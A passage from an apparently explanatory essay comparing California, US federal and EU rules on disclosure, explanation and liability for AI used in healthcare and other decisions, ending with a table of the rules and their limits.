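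SB 503 doesn't require anyone to pass this information on to the doctor who uses the system or to the patient. It also has no penalties of its own and names no agency to enforce it. Hospitals and developers can't use compliance with it as a defence against a claim of discrimination.

### The two vetoes

National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* describes AB 1979 and AB 2575 as protecting patients and defending nurses' judgment. The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills, but Newsom signed only AB 1979. AB 2575 would have barred employers from punishing a worker "based solely" on overriding or relying on clinical AI, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026). It would also have let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. Hospitals opposed the bill, arguing in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB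 2575* (2026) that AI is "simply used to assist" with patient care.

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom gave two reasons for his veto. He thought "based solely" was an impractical standard of proof, and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The first objection is convincing, because a nurse who lost shifts after ignoring an AI alert would have had to show that her employer had no other reason for cutting them, and an employer can usually find one. The second is weaker, because the bill did not require the commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But the commissioner would often have needed some medical knowledge to tell a genuine complaint about a nurse's work from an excuse.

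AB 1979 may protect the nurse a little, because a hospital that punishes its staff for overriding AI is hardly preserving their ability to exercise independent judgment. But AB 1979 gives her no right to take a complaint to the Labor Commissioner.

The bill's other half dealt with lawsuits. California law already bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that ends their own liability. Suppose a patient is owed $1 million, and a jury would put 60% of the blame on the developer and 40% on the clinician. If the developer could show a superseding cause, it would owe nothing. Under the bill, it could still have argued that the clinician was partly at fault, but it could not have used her failure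 to override the AI to avoid liability entirely.

Neither of the reported reasons for the veto concerns this half of the bill. In California, a developer can't blame the AI for acting alone but can still try to put all the blame on the doctor who didn't stop it, which is the worry behind Elish's "moral crumple zone".

The second vetoed bill, SB 903, dealt with psychotherapy. It would have required therapists to get a patient's informed consent before using AI to record, transcribe or screen them, and required a licensed professional to approve AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans. It would also have barred companies from marketing chatbots as therapy. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) shows that the bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom objected that its definitions were so broad that they could harm legitimate clinical tools not meant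 to replace psychotherapy.

### Other American rules

Rhode Island's 2026 notice law is much narrower than AB 3030 because it covers only AI that takes notes during a patient's visit. Patients who receive the notice can object to having software listen to them, but the law doesn't require notice about AI that recommends their treatment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses more on what clinicians can see. Under a 2016 federal law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies these conditions and encourages developers to describe the software's inputs, methods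 and supporting evidence in plain language.

The exemption lets the clinician's review replace the regulator's. This looks optimistic given the CORA experiment, in which physicians had the kind of access the FDA has in mind and still sometimes switched from right answers to wrong ones.

A 2024 federal rule on health-record software goes further than SB 503 in some ways. Developers who want federal certification must tell users about the decision-support tools they supply, including who funded a tool's development and how they tested any predictive tools. Under such a rule, doctors using Practice Fusion's software might have learned who was paying for the pain alerts. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed removing these requirements.

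### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European data protection law restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. This resembles the ban that California dropped and raises the same question about nominal approval. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A European patient could try to apply that reasoning to a doctor who approved 59 doses without opening a record.

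In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the trade-secrecy case about a refused phone contract, the same court said that the company must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the customer can understand. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but the court suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result might.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also applies when AI only advises a human decision-maker. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision seriously affects a person in a way they consider harmful, that person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act's list of covered systems includes software for emergency triage and credit scoring, but not for investment advice. The list also omits most diagnostic software,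 because the Act classes it as high-risk under separate provisions for medical devices. A patient could therefore use this right to ask why she waited four hours in an emergency department, but not why software rated her scan as normal.

The Act also requires the developer of a high-risk system to tell the organisations using it how accurate it is, and to design it so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing it must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation will be hard to use until the rest of the high-risk rules apply.

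The table sorts the main rules by what disclosure they require and who receives it. It omits AB 1979's duty to preserve judgment because that duty requires no disclosure.

| Kind of disclosure | Rule | Recipient | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of use | AB 3030 | Patient | Not needed once a licensed provider has reviewed the message |
| Notice of use | Rhode Island's 2026 law | Patient | AI note-taking only |
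| Notice of use | EU AI Act | Person subject to a listed high-risk system | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Performance | SB 503 | Hospital or practice | Only systems with an identified risk of bias |
| Performance | Federal health-record rule | Clinician | Proposed for removal |
| Performance | EU AI Act | Organisation using the system | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Explanation | FDA guidance | Clinician | Only software that seeks the exemption |
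| Explanation | EU data protection law | Person subject to the decision | Solely automated decisions |
| Explanation | EU AI Act | Person harmed by the decision | Excludes most diagnostic software |
| Interests | Federal health-record rule | Clinician | Proposed for removal |
| Interests | California's confidentiality act | Patient | Paid messages about certain serious conditions |

None of the performance rules requires that patients be given accuracy figures. This is partly sensible, because a hospital can judge a validation study better than a patient waiting for a biopsy can. But the hospital will know from SB 503's documents whether a system's training data included many people like that patient, and SB 503 does not prevent her doctor from telling her.
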